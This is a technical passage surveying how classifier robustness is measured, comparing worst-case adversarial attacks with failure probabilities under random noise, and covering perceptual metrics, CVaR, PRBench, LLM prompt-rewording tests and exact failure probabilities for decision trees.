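Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline. For the two ResNet-50s in the table, the advantage comes entirely from one attack, which alters the image in its JPEG-compressed form. Under that attack, the ℓ2 network is 39.7% accurate and the ℓ∞ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2 network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞ network 10.4%. Like the corruption benchmarks, UA2 weights every effect equally, so the choice of effects can determine the ranking.

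The benchmark's first version, which used 100 ImageNet classes, also showed how a norm-ball test can mislead a developer. Raising the ℓ∞ limit used in training kept improving robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, but from about 8/255 upward it reduced robustness to the withheld attacks. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together doubled the computation but raised the average score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

All these tests still search for the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues note that without the search, their effects reduce accuracy only moderately, about as much as the usual corruption benchmarks do. Real snowflakes aren't positioned to cause errors, so a classifier that scores poorly on optimised snow could still perform well in a blizzard.

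In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models that link pictures and text, including six versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on pixel attacks. These six did about as well as the standard CLIP models on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They did worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, where they scored 34.17%, and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, where they scored 31.6%. Resistance to pixel attacks gave no protection against misleading words and may have made the problem worse. The words in these photographs were added deliberately, but shop names and stickers near a road sign could have the same effect by accident.

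### Measuring size as people see it

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm with a learned measure of visual similarity. They run two pictures through a neural network, record the activity of its internal layers, rescale it and join it into one long list φ(*x*). The distance between the pictures is then

$$d(x,x')=\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert_2$$

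and the perturbation set contains every picture within a chosen distance of the original. A slight tilt or a change of tint may alter many pixels but few of the patterns that the network detects, so this set can include changes that a norm ball leaves out. *Perceptual adversarial training* trains the classifier on the most damaging pictures an attack finds in the set.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their networks on five kinds of attack, including warping and recolouring, without training on any of them. Their accuracy was more than double that of the next best method when a picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks.

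The method assumes that distance inside a network matches how different pictures look to people. Laidlaw and colleagues checked this by asking people which attacked pictures they could tell from the originals, and found good agreement. But Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that such measures are circular, because they use neural networks to define the changes that neural networks should withstand. If the measuring network is insensitive to a change that matters, such as a different digit on a speed limit sign, the set will include pictures whose correct label has changed.

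The method also assumes that changes which preserve the label look small. A stop sign in thick fog looks very different from one in sunshine, but it is still a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody can detect from changes that merely preserve the content. A perceptual ball better approximates the first kind, but rain and fog on the road are the second kind. This fits the small benefit that Kireev and colleagues found from a related form of training on corrupted pictures.

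### From a known set to an unknown one

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, kept the known set and asked how much worse a classifier could do on a larger one. They split the classifier into a part *h* that turns a picture into a list of features and a top layer that turns the features into scores. The *variation* of the features over a set *T* is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

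$$V_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

Let *S* be the set used in training and *T* a larger set that contains it. Write *L*<sub>S</sub> and *L*<sub>T</sub> for the average worst-case loss on each. If a change of one unit in the features can change the scores by at most σ, and a change of one unit in the scores can change the loss by at most ρ, then

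$$L_T \;\le\; L_S+\rho\,\sigma\,V_T(h)$$

To see why, take the most damaging version of a picture in *S* and the most damaging version in *T*. Both belong to *T*, so on average their features differ by at most *V*<sub>T</sub>, and their losses by at most ρσ times that. For example, if the worst-case loss under pixel noise is 0.3, ρσ is 1 and tilting the camera moves the features by at most 0.2 on average, then the worst-case loss under tilt is at most 0.5. (This treats the small pixel changes as part of the tilt set.)

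The formula depends on the variation over the unknown set, which nobody can measure. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that features which vary little over the known set also vary little over the unknown one, up to some fixed rate of growth. They prove this for linear features under certain conditions. They also add a training penalty that reduces variation over the known set. In their experiments, the penalty improved accuracy under unforeseen attacks, and combining it with perceptual training worked best.

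The assumption may fail badly for a real network. If a network rounds every pixel to black or white, small pixel changes to a digit don't change its features at all, but tilting the digit can change thousands of roundings across a test set. The variation over the known set is therefore zero and gives no indication of the variation under tilt. The bound still holds for such a network, but a tester would have to produce tilted pictures to calculate it, and could then measure the accuracy on them directly.

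### Rewording a question

Language models offer a clearer case because the rewordings that keep a request's meaning form a natural set of harmless changes. People do word the same request differently, and we don't need a norm to describe these differences. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured both average and worst-case performance over the same rewordings.

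They took requests from a standard test of instruction-following, had GPT-4 write ten new versions of each, and checked and corrected these by hand for meaning and fluency. Each model answered all eleven versions. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the probability that each answer was better than its own, so a score of 50 means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. For each request they recorded the score for the original wording, the average over all eleven wordings, the lowest score and the highest score. They then averaged each of these figures over the requests.

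| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-70b | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 |
| Llama-2-13b | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 |
| Mistral-7b | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 |
| Llama-2-7b | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 |
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 |

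These models are now old, but comparing the two ways of testing them is still useful. The same two models come out best under both, in opposite order. The rankings differ more below them, where Mistral-7b is fourth by its average score and last by its worst, while ChatGPT rises from fifth to third. The five lower models are within 1.3 points of one another in the worst case but differ by up to 8.7 points on average. As with the CIFAR-10 networks that all scored close to zero under AutoAttack, most models do so badly in the worst case that their scores hardly separate them. Ranking the models by their scores on the original wording alone comes closer to the average ranking than ranking them by their worst scores does.

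The worst score also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Cao and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-70b with every possible selection of the eleven:

| Number of wordings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 29.18 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| Worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 15.40 | 11.19 | 9.38 |

They consider ten rewordings enough because the curve flattens. But the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by 0.55 points, or about 6% of what remained, and people can word a request in far more than eleven ways. So 9.38 is an upper limit on the true worst case, just as accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case robustness. Laboratories that use different numbers of rewordings can't compare their worst scores, but they could compare their averages if they drew wordings from the same source.

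Chance can also exaggerate the worst case. A language model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, and a judge may score similar answers differently. The lowest of eleven scores would then be below the average even if the wording made no difference. A tester can estimate this effect by asking the original question eleven times and noting the lowest score.

A tester has to search for bad wordings separately for each model. The three Llama models shared the same worst wording in only 2% of cases, and hardly any wording was the worst for all seven models. Cao and colleagues also could not predict the worst wording from how probable the model found the text or from its internal activity. When they prompted Llama-2-70b to pick which of its best and worst wordings would produce the better answer, it was right 58.9% of the time, and the other models they tested this way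 did no better than chance. A tester therefore has to run the model on the wordings, as in the grid search over rotations. Even the forecasts of Angell and colleagues needed measurements on a random sample of the rewordings.

Cao and colleagues tried a remedy that resembles randomised smoothing. As the model wrote each answer, it averaged its word probabilities over all eleven wordings. This gives the same answer whichever of the eleven the user types, but takes several times as much computation. Llama-2-70b then scored 31.36, above its usual average and 22 points above its worst score. Llama-2-13b scored only 17.26, much better than its worst score of 4.83 but almost 7 points below its average.

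Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks each question once, with all eleven wordings equally likely, should expect the average score and will use the worst wording about once in eleven questions. But neither score reflects how the company's own customers phrase things. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and the average weights all eleven equally, though some may be phrasings that hardly anyone would type. Unlike the road-sign engineer, who can't record future weather, a company with a popular model receives real wordings every day and can sample its test from those.

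## Measuring failure probability without knowing the noise distribution

A company can estimate how often its model fails by testing it on a sample of its users' real wordings, without searching for the worst case. The road-sign engineer could do the same for any noise the camera can record in quantity. For other noise, anyone measuring a failure probability has to choose a distribution, and the result may depend heavily on that choice.

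Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) argue in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* for measuring the average failure rate anyway. Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from scans to which imperfect equipment adds random noise. Worst-case training might make the network withstand every small perturbation on 80% of scans, while random noise often makes it misclassify the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it withstands every small perturbation on far fewer scans. If noise makes the first network wrong half the time on that 20%, it misclassifies 10% of noisy scans and the second misclassifies 5%, yet a worst-case test would rank the first higher.

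They call their measure the *statistically robust risk*. It is the average loss under a chosen noise distribution *Q*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big]$$

If the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this risk is the failure probability averaged over all images. Estimating it takes little computation, because one noisy copy of each image is often enough. A single copy provides almost no information about the failure probability of its own image, but the estimation errors average out over a large test set. With 10,000 images and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Only estimating the failure probability of a single, very robust image requires a method such as multilevel splitting. Training on this risk means adding random noise to the training images, so it takes no more computation than ordinary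 training.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth accept that the noise a classifier meets in use usually can't be modelled accurately. They advise choosing a distribution that reflects the kinds of perturbation the classifier should withstand, and they found that robustness to one distribution carried over well to others. If that were true of all noise, the choice of distribution would hardly matter.

### Between the average and the maximum

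The average loss can be low even if a few perturbations cause very large losses, and the maximum loss depends only on the worst one. Several measures lie between the two. Suppose ten equally likely perturbations of a photograph produce losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 and 6.0.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 |
| Level that at most a tenth of the losses exceed | 2.0 |
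| Loss norm with *q* = 2 | 2.02 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 4.0 |
| Loss norm with *q* = 10 | 4.77 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 6.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 |

With only ten perturbations, the worst tenth is a single loss, so its average is the maximum. With 1,000 perturbations, the worst tenth would be the 100 highest losses, and their average is usually lower than the maximum.

The loss norms come from a 2021 proposal by Rice and others, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, describe as follows:

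$$\lVert \ell\rVert_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

With *q* = 1 this is the mean. As *q* grows, the highest losses dominate, and the limit is the *essential supremum*, the highest loss apart from any that occur with probability zero. The essential supremum excludes an error at one isolated point of the perturbation set, which a worst-case test would count.

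Robey and colleagues object that these norms are hard to compute during training and that *q* has no clear practical meaning. In the example, the loss of 6.0 accounts for 88% of the sum of squares, and a tester who tries only five of the ten perturbations will miss it half the time. The road-sign engineer also could not say whether a camera needs *q* = 2 or *q* = 10.

One proposed parameter, a tolerance ρ, is easier to interpret. An image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause an error. For losses in general, the corresponding measure is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. In the example, this level is 2.0 for ρ = 0.1, and it would stay at 2.0 even if the highest loss rose from 6.0 to 600.

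To train a network, they use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst share ρ of the losses. One can write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{u}\Big\{u+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\max(\ell-u,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

With *u* = 2, only the loss of 6.0 in the example is higher than *u*. It is 4.0 higher and has a probability of 0.1, so the formula for the worst fifth gives 2 + (0.1 × 4.0)/0.2 = 4.0, as in the table. For any fixed *u*, the formula contains only an ordinary average, so a program can estimate it from random draws. CVaR is never lower than the level it stands in for, so reducing CVaR lowers an upper bound on that level.

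Robey and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 their method beat every competing method by six percentage points when the classifier had to be correct under 99% of the perturbations of an image in an ℓ∞ ball. They also show that in some high-dimensional problems, allowing rare errors does not reduce accuracy on unaltered data, while requiring full worst-case robustness does.

CVaR is also useful when *Q* itself is in doubt. The average loss over the worst tenth of perturbations is also the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no perturbation more than ten times as likely as *Q* does. The distribution that reaches this maximum gives ten times the usual weight to the worst tenth and none to the rest. So if the failure probability is one in 10,000 under *Q*, it is at most one in 1,000 under any noise within this tenfold limit. Taking the worst case over a set of distributions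 in this way is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation.

An engineer who has recorded all the relevant kinds of weather, but may have misjudged how common each is, could reasonably rely on such a limit. However, the limit gives no protection against noise that *Q* almost never produces. For example, if *Q* draws each of a picture's 3,072 values independently and uniformly, the chance that every value falls in the darkest tenth of its range is 10⁻³⁰⁷². An ordinary cloud can darken the whole picture that much, so a factor of ten, or even a billion, would be far too small to cover it.

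### Searching for the most damaging distribution

In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang and colleagues try to avoid naming a distribution. They name a family *P* of distributions instead, all confined to the perturbation set, and search it for the one under which the classifier does worst:

$$R_P=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\inf_{Q\in P}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim Q}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big]$$

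The family consists of *Gaussian mixtures*, which combine several bell curves with different centres and spreads. A mixture over all the values in a picture would have far too many parameters, so the method draws only 128 or 256 numbers from the mixture and enlarges them into a full-size pattern by *bicubic interpolation*, a standard way to enlarge photographs smoothly. It then squeezes the pattern into the ℓ∞ ball. The program adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's lead for the correct answer, much as one trains a network.

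They ran the search with four levels of freedom for the noise distribution, which could be the same for every picture or depend on the picture's label, its content, or both. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbations | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.77% | 99.49% |
| Optimised, same for every picture | 98.21% | 95.15% |
| Optimised for each label | 96.57% | 92.95% |
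| Optimised for each picture | 96.53% | 90.31% |
| Optimised for picture and label | 95.56% | 89.71% |
| Gradient attack, 20 steps | 23.26% | 9.27% |

The noise figures exceed the network's accuracy of 86.42% on unaltered pictures, so they evidently cover only pictures that it classified correctly without noise. A stronger attack might lower the attack figures further.

At that limit, uniform noise causes errors 0.51% of the time, while the optimised distributions cause them 4.85% to 10.29% of the time. Someone who assumed uniform noise could therefore underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten to twenty, even if the real noise stayed within the same ball. The most damaging distribution found still causes far fewer errors than the attack.

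The relevant row depends on how the noise arises. Wang and colleagues give constant vibration and temperature drift as examples of noise that doesn't depend on the picture. Sensor noise that is stronger in dark areas does depend on it, as does motion blur. Noise that depends on the correct label is harder to justify for a road-sign camera, because rain falls on both stop signs and yield signs. It could arise, though, if stop signs stood under trees more often than yield signs did.

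### How the worst case comes back

The search requires the tester to choose a family of distributions instead of a single distribution. If the family is unrestricted, the measure equals worst-case robustness and so has no advantage over it. Wang and colleagues prove this with a *point mass*, a distribution that puts all its probability on a single perturbation.

If the ball around an image contains an error, a noise distribution that puts all its probability on that error gives the image a score of zero. An image with no error in its ball scores one under every distribution on the ball. The average worst-case score is therefore the share of images with no error in the ball.

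Point masses are unrealistic as noise, but excluding them and allowing only continuous distributions changes the score if the errors are isolated points. A continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting an isolated point, so a classifier with only such errors would score 100%, even if every image had one.

A neural network's scores normally change continuously with the picture. If a wrong answer has the highest score for one picture, it also has the highest score for all sufficiently similar pictures, so samples from a narrow enough bell curve centred on that picture will almost always cause an error. A family that contains every continuous distribution would therefore give almost the same score as an attack. The gap between 89.71% and 9.27% must come from patterns the generator can't produce and patterns the search failed to find.

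The experiments support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed the enlarging step and optimised the noise directly on the pixels, the score with seven bell curves fell from 89.72% to 84.10%. The classifier and the ball stayed the same, so the 5.6-point drop came entirely from how they generated the noise. They left the version without enlarging out of their main results because its training was unstable and required a lot of computation.

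The search also fails to find the lowest score within its own family of noise distributions. With twelve bell curves, the score for noise that is the same for every picture was 95.53%, slightly higher than the 95.15% with seven. A mixture of twelve can imitate any mixture of seven, so its true minimum can't be higher. The published scores, like accuracy under attack, are therefore only upper limits on the worst case. They are conservative compared with the scores for uniform noise, which are higher, but real noise from the same family could still produce a lower score.

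One restriction has a clear physical meaning, which is that the noise can't adapt to the picture. Write acc(δ) for the share of images that the classifier gets right when the same pattern δ is added to all of them. Under noise that doesn't depend on the picture, the average accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{acc}(\delta)\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{acc}(\delta)$$

because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The right side is the accuracy under a *universal perturbation*, the single pattern in the set that causes the most errors over the whole test set. Suppose an attack can fool the classifier on every image by using a different pattern each time, but no single pattern fools it on more than 20% of them. Then no noise in the ball that is independent of the picture can cause more than 20% errors on average, whatever its distribution.

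The road-sign engineer could use this bound for a smudge that darkens the same part of every picture by the same amount, but not for fog, because the change fog makes depends on the picture.

Requiring independence between pixels is another restriction with a physical basis, and for a linear classifier it reduced the protection needed by a factor of ten. An engineer can't check a limit such as "seven bell curves, enlarged smoothly" against a camera, because it has no physical basis and only describes the software the tester happened to use.

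### PRBench: which training helps against random noise

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. They found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. This is surprising because one would expect training on random noise to work best against random noise. They also found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures and carried over less well from training pictures to new ones. They cautiously propose the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness.

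The table shows part of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise, which changes each colour value by up to 0.03 or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD is a standard multi-step gradient attack. KL-PGD changes the network's output probabilities as much as possible without using the correct label. AT-PR looks for the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors and trains on it. "Kept" is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under noise, *PRBench*'s measure of probabilistic robustness. "Right" is that share multiplied by the accuracy on unaltered pictures, which makes it a share of all test pictures.

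| Training | Unaltered | Kept, 0.03 | Kept, 0.12 | Right, 0.03 | Right, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD attacks | 87.6% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
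| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

At 0.03, close to the usual attack limit of 8/255, training on uniform noise kept 99.12% of correct answers and PGD training kept 99.63%. No method could have improved on uniform-noise training by more than 0.88 points. PGD training was half a point better on this measure but lost more than ten points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Counting all test pictures, the network trained on uniform noise was about ten points better than the PGD-trained network, and even the ordinary network beat all three adversarial methods.

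The half-point improvement cut the errors that noise causes by more than half, from 0.88% to 0.37%. But the two percentages cover different sets of pictures, because each network is tested only on pictures it classifies correctly without noise. A less accurate network may therefore be tested mainly on easy pictures, which could explain part of the apparent gain.

The advantage of adversarial training is more convincing at 0.12, where the noise is four times as strong as the mild noise and leaves plenty of room for improvement. KL-PGD training beat training on uniform noise by 16.5 points over all pictures. But training on Gaussian noise came within 3.3 points of KL-PGD training and matched standard PGD training. The kind of noise used in training thus mattered about as much as the decision to use attacks. An engineer who expected noise as strong as 0.12 would presumably also train on noise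 of that strength.

The comparison between CVaR and PGD also depends on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the code by Robey and colleagues includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise. They removed these images from their tests, arguing that a wrong answer that stays wrong isn't meaningfully robust. At a tolerance of 1%, the CVaR network then scores 92.6% and the PGD network 98.0%. Multiplying these scores by accuracy on unaltered images puts CVaR slightly ahead, at roughly 83.2% to 82.2%. Plain uniform noise beats both, at roughly 89.4%.

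Leaving out those pictures makes sense for a researcher measuring how often noise changes an answer, but the road-sign engineer wants to know how many signs the camera will misread, including those it misreads in clear weather.

*PRBench* also compares performance on training pictures and new ones. For PGD training, accuracy on the training pictures was 25.0 points higher under attack and 11.4 points higher under mild noise. For training on uniform noise, the gap under mild noise was only 4.8 points. If the score on new pictures is 99.63%, the score on training pictures can be at most 0.37 points higher, so the reported gaps must include pictures that the network misclassified before any perturbation. Much of the gap may therefore be ordinary overfitting rather than a special weakness under noise.

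The paper also gives a theoretical reason. An average over random perturbations changes smoothly as training adjusts the network, but a maximum can change abruptly when a different perturbation becomes the worst. The paper's bound on overfitting therefore contains an extra term for adversarial training, though the bound doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

The benchmark includes three noise distributions, which gives some evidence on whether the distribution matters. With noise of size 0.12, the PGD-trained network kept 94.9% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 91.5% under Gaussian noise and 91.3% under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. For all five networks in this comparison, the Gaussian and Laplace results differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at every noise level.

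This agrees with the claim by Wang, Webb and Rainforth that robustness carries over between distributions. However, all three kinds of noise change each colour value independently. When thousands of small independent changes add up, the total depends mostly on their variance and very little on the shape of their distribution, so testing three shapes is similar to testing one shape at three strengths. Wang and colleagues' optimised noise changed neighbouring pixels together. Even when it was the same for every picture, it caused almost ten times as many errors as uniform noise, although some of that increase came from tailoring the patterns to the classifier.

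### Probabilistic adversarial training

The *PRBench* results suggest combining the two approaches, using attacks to find errors but giving less weight to the most extreme ones. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) develops a method with that aim. It starts from two distributions over pictures. One is Gaussian noise around the original picture. The other weights each picture in proportion to e<sup>cℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the classifier's loss on that picture and *c* is a constant, so pictures with a high loss are more likely. Adversarial examples lie where the two distributions overlap, so pushing them apart should make such examples rarer.

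They measure the separation by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and prove that

$$1-p_Q\;\ge\;1-\frac{\log Z-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}}{\gamma}$$

Here *p*<sub>Q</sub> is the failure probability under the Gaussian noise *Q*, *H*(*Q*) is the entropy of that noise, *Z* is the constant that makes the second distribution add up to one, and γ is the lowest value of *c*ℓ at any error. If one writes out the divergence, *Z* and the entropy cancel, and the numerator is simply *c* times the average loss under the noise. The bound becomes

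$$p_Q\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}}$$

where ℓ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss at any error. This is Markov's inequality. If errors have a loss of at least ℓ<sub>min</sub>, then frequent errors would push the average loss up, so a low average means that errors are rare.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. When the network makes an error, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 under noise therefore means that the failure probability is at most 0.01/0.69, or 1.4%, while an average loss of 0.7 gives no useful bound.

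Since the numerator is the average loss under noise, the theorem is a reason to minimise the statistically robust risk, which plain noise training already does, but it isn't by itself a reason to use attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir use attacks to find informative pictures. Their program takes 100 gradient steps per picture, adding a little random noise at each step, so that it samples from the overlap of the two distributions. It then weights each sample by e<sup>−cℓ</sup> to correct for oversampling high losses, just as importance sampling did for rare crashes.

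The full correction fails in practice because the program makes only one perturbation per picture, so the weights would nearly eliminate the difficult pictures from training. The weights therefore use 0.001 in place of *c*, which is 0.42. A sample with a loss of 5 would count about an eighth as much as one with a loss of 0.1 under the full correction, but it counts 99.5% as much under the reduced one. The paper describes the weights as a penalty on extreme examples, but the penalty in this case is only half a percent.

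In each column, the table compares their method with the best of six other adversarial training methods, which is not always the same one. The attack has a limit of 8/255, and the noise columns again cover only initially correct answers.

| Data and network | Under attack: best rival | New method | Noise 0.1: best rival | New method | Noise 0.2: best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
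| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 32.5% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.8% | 31.9% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 26.9% | 17.5% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.7% | 17.3% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% |

Of these seven methods, the new one ranks last in accuracy under attack in all four comparisons and first in accuracy under random noise. Its leads under noise are small, between 0.1 and 0.3 points at the lower noise level and between 0.3 and 3.5 at the higher one. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report no repeated training runs, so some of these leads could be due to chance.

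When all pictures are counted, the result at the lower noise level changes, and clean logit pairing is ahead of the new method in all four comparisons because it is more accurate on unaltered pictures. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version. At the higher noise level, the new method still leads, by 0.9 to 2.6 points.

It is unclear how much the weights contribute. Removing them lowered the score at the higher noise level by 3.1 points for the larger network on CIFAR-100, but raised it by 0.05 for the smaller one. With the same weights added to training on a single-step attack, accuracy under the multi-step attack rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for the larger CIFAR-10 network and stayed at practically zero for the other three. Weights that differ by less than one percent are unlikely to cause such a jump directly. Chance differences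 between training runs are a more plausible explanation and could also account for gains of two or three points elsewhere.

The comparison also leaves out training on plain random noise, the simplest way to reduce the average loss in the bound. *PRBench* reports that, under Gaussian noise of size 0.1, the network trained on Gaussian noise classified 77.8% of all pictures correctly and the PGD-trained network classified 79.2% correctly. Each pass through the training pictures took 3 seconds with random noise and 30 seconds with PGD attacks.

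## Whether the errors an attack finds are the errors noise would cause

Suppose a classifier takes only two inputs, and noise adds an independent draw from a standard bell curve to each. Near point A, everything beyond a straight line at distance 2 is an error. By the half-space formula that Ford and colleagues used, noise pushes A over the line 2.3% of the time. Near point B, the only errors lie in a square box 0.05 wide, which begins at distance 1.5. The chance of landing in the box is roughly the density of the noise there times the area of the box:

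$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-1.525^2/2}\times 0.05^2 \;\approx\; 0.00012$$

or 0.012%. A perfect attack finds an error at distance 1.5 from B and at distance 2 from A, so it ranks B as less robust. But noise causes errors at A about 180 times as often.

The gap widens with more inputs. In ten dimensions, noise still crosses a flat boundary at distance 2 in 2.3% of draws, but hits a ten-dimensional box of the same width in only about three of every 10¹⁸ draws. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks on real classifiers mostly find boundaries like A's or boxes like B's.

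### Measurements with known errors

In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler compare the two measures on tabular data, where each input is a quantity such as a temperature and the tester can often say how large its measurement error is. They calculate the probability that noise changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. In one of their examples, an insurer uses a classifier to accept or reject applicants. If a rejected applicant challenges the decision, the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same answer. It could also pass the least robust cases to a human assessor.

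The distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer can mislead the insurer because it doesn't depend on the shape of the rest of the boundary. Suppose the classifier accepts applicants only if their income and health score both exceed a threshold. Anna exceeds both thresholds by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Ben exceeds the income threshold by one standard deviation and the health threshold by five. Both are one standard deviation from the nearest rejection, but independent Gaussian errors would change the decision for Anna 29% of the time and for Ben only 16%.

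The direction of the noise matters too, even when the boundary is straight. If the boundary is at distance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 across it and 2 along it, the classifier's answer changes 2.3% of the time. Swapping the two standard deviations raises this to 31%. Measuring distance in units of the measurement error would correct for this, but wouldn't help with Anna and Ben.

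Scher and Trügler trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on measurements of iris flowers, and a neural network on 32 inputs from Ionosphere, a collection of radar measurements. For each test case, they used 10,000 noisy copies to estimate how often noise changes the classifier's answer, then searched for the nearest input that gets a different answer. The cases ranked somewhat differently on the two measures. The rankings agreed best at a noise level that depends on the classifier, but the noise in real use depends on the instruments. Correlated errors in different inputs also changed the estimates on the iris data, but made little difference on Ionosphere.

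The noise in those tests was invented, so a third test used a realistic estimate of the noise. A neural network predicted whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would fall below 10 kilometres, based on ten weather variables from a reconstruction of the weather on a 25-kilometre grid. The reconstruction comes in ten slightly different versions, which show how uncertain each variable is at each hour and how those uncertainties are correlated. For many of the predictions, the probability that the noise would leave the answer unchanged was close to 100%, and it was never below 50%. A distance can't provide these probabilities. The noise estimate is still rough, because ten versions are very few for estimating the 45 correlations between ten variables.

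With 10,000 random draws, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most half a percentage point, whether there are ten inputs or the 3,072 of a small CIFAR-10 picture. The paper's claim that random sampling is bound to fail with many inputs, because the draws can't explore the whole space, is therefore too pessimistic for estimating a probability. Rare failures are hard to sample however many inputs there are. Describing the noise does get harder with more inputs, since ten inputs have 55 variances and covariances and 3,072 have about 4.7 million.

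### Exact failure probabilities for decision trees

For some classifiers, the tester can calculate the probability that noise changes the answer, without sampling. A *decision tree* compares one input at a time with a threshold, for example to check whether a petal is longer than 2.5 centimetres. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, use these thresholds to calculate that probability.

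They collect all the thresholds for each input and cut the space of inputs at every one of them. This divides the space into boxes, and the tree gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. They classify the centre of each box, calculate the probability that noise lands in it, and add up the probabilities of all boxes with the original answer. The sum is the probability that the answer stays the same. If input *i* has *t*<sub>i</sub> thresholds and there are *N* inputs, the number of boxes is

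$$n_{\text{boxes}}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}(t_i+1)$$

The method also works for random forests and for XGBoost, which builds a series of trees that correct one another. The tester has to combine the thresholds of all the trees first, because averaging the results for single trees can give the wrong result. Suppose three trees in a forest agree on an answer, and noise changes each tree's answer 10% of the time. The majority answer changes 10% of the time if the trees always change together, but never changes if no two trees change on the same draw.

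For 15 test flowers from the iris data, the probability that a decision tree's answer stays the same under noise ranged from 56.7% to 99.99%. The tree had up to four levels, and each input had Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. In another test, where some inputs could only have positive errors, the probability was exactly 100% for several flowers, because their measurements were already above the highest threshold and the noise could only raise them.

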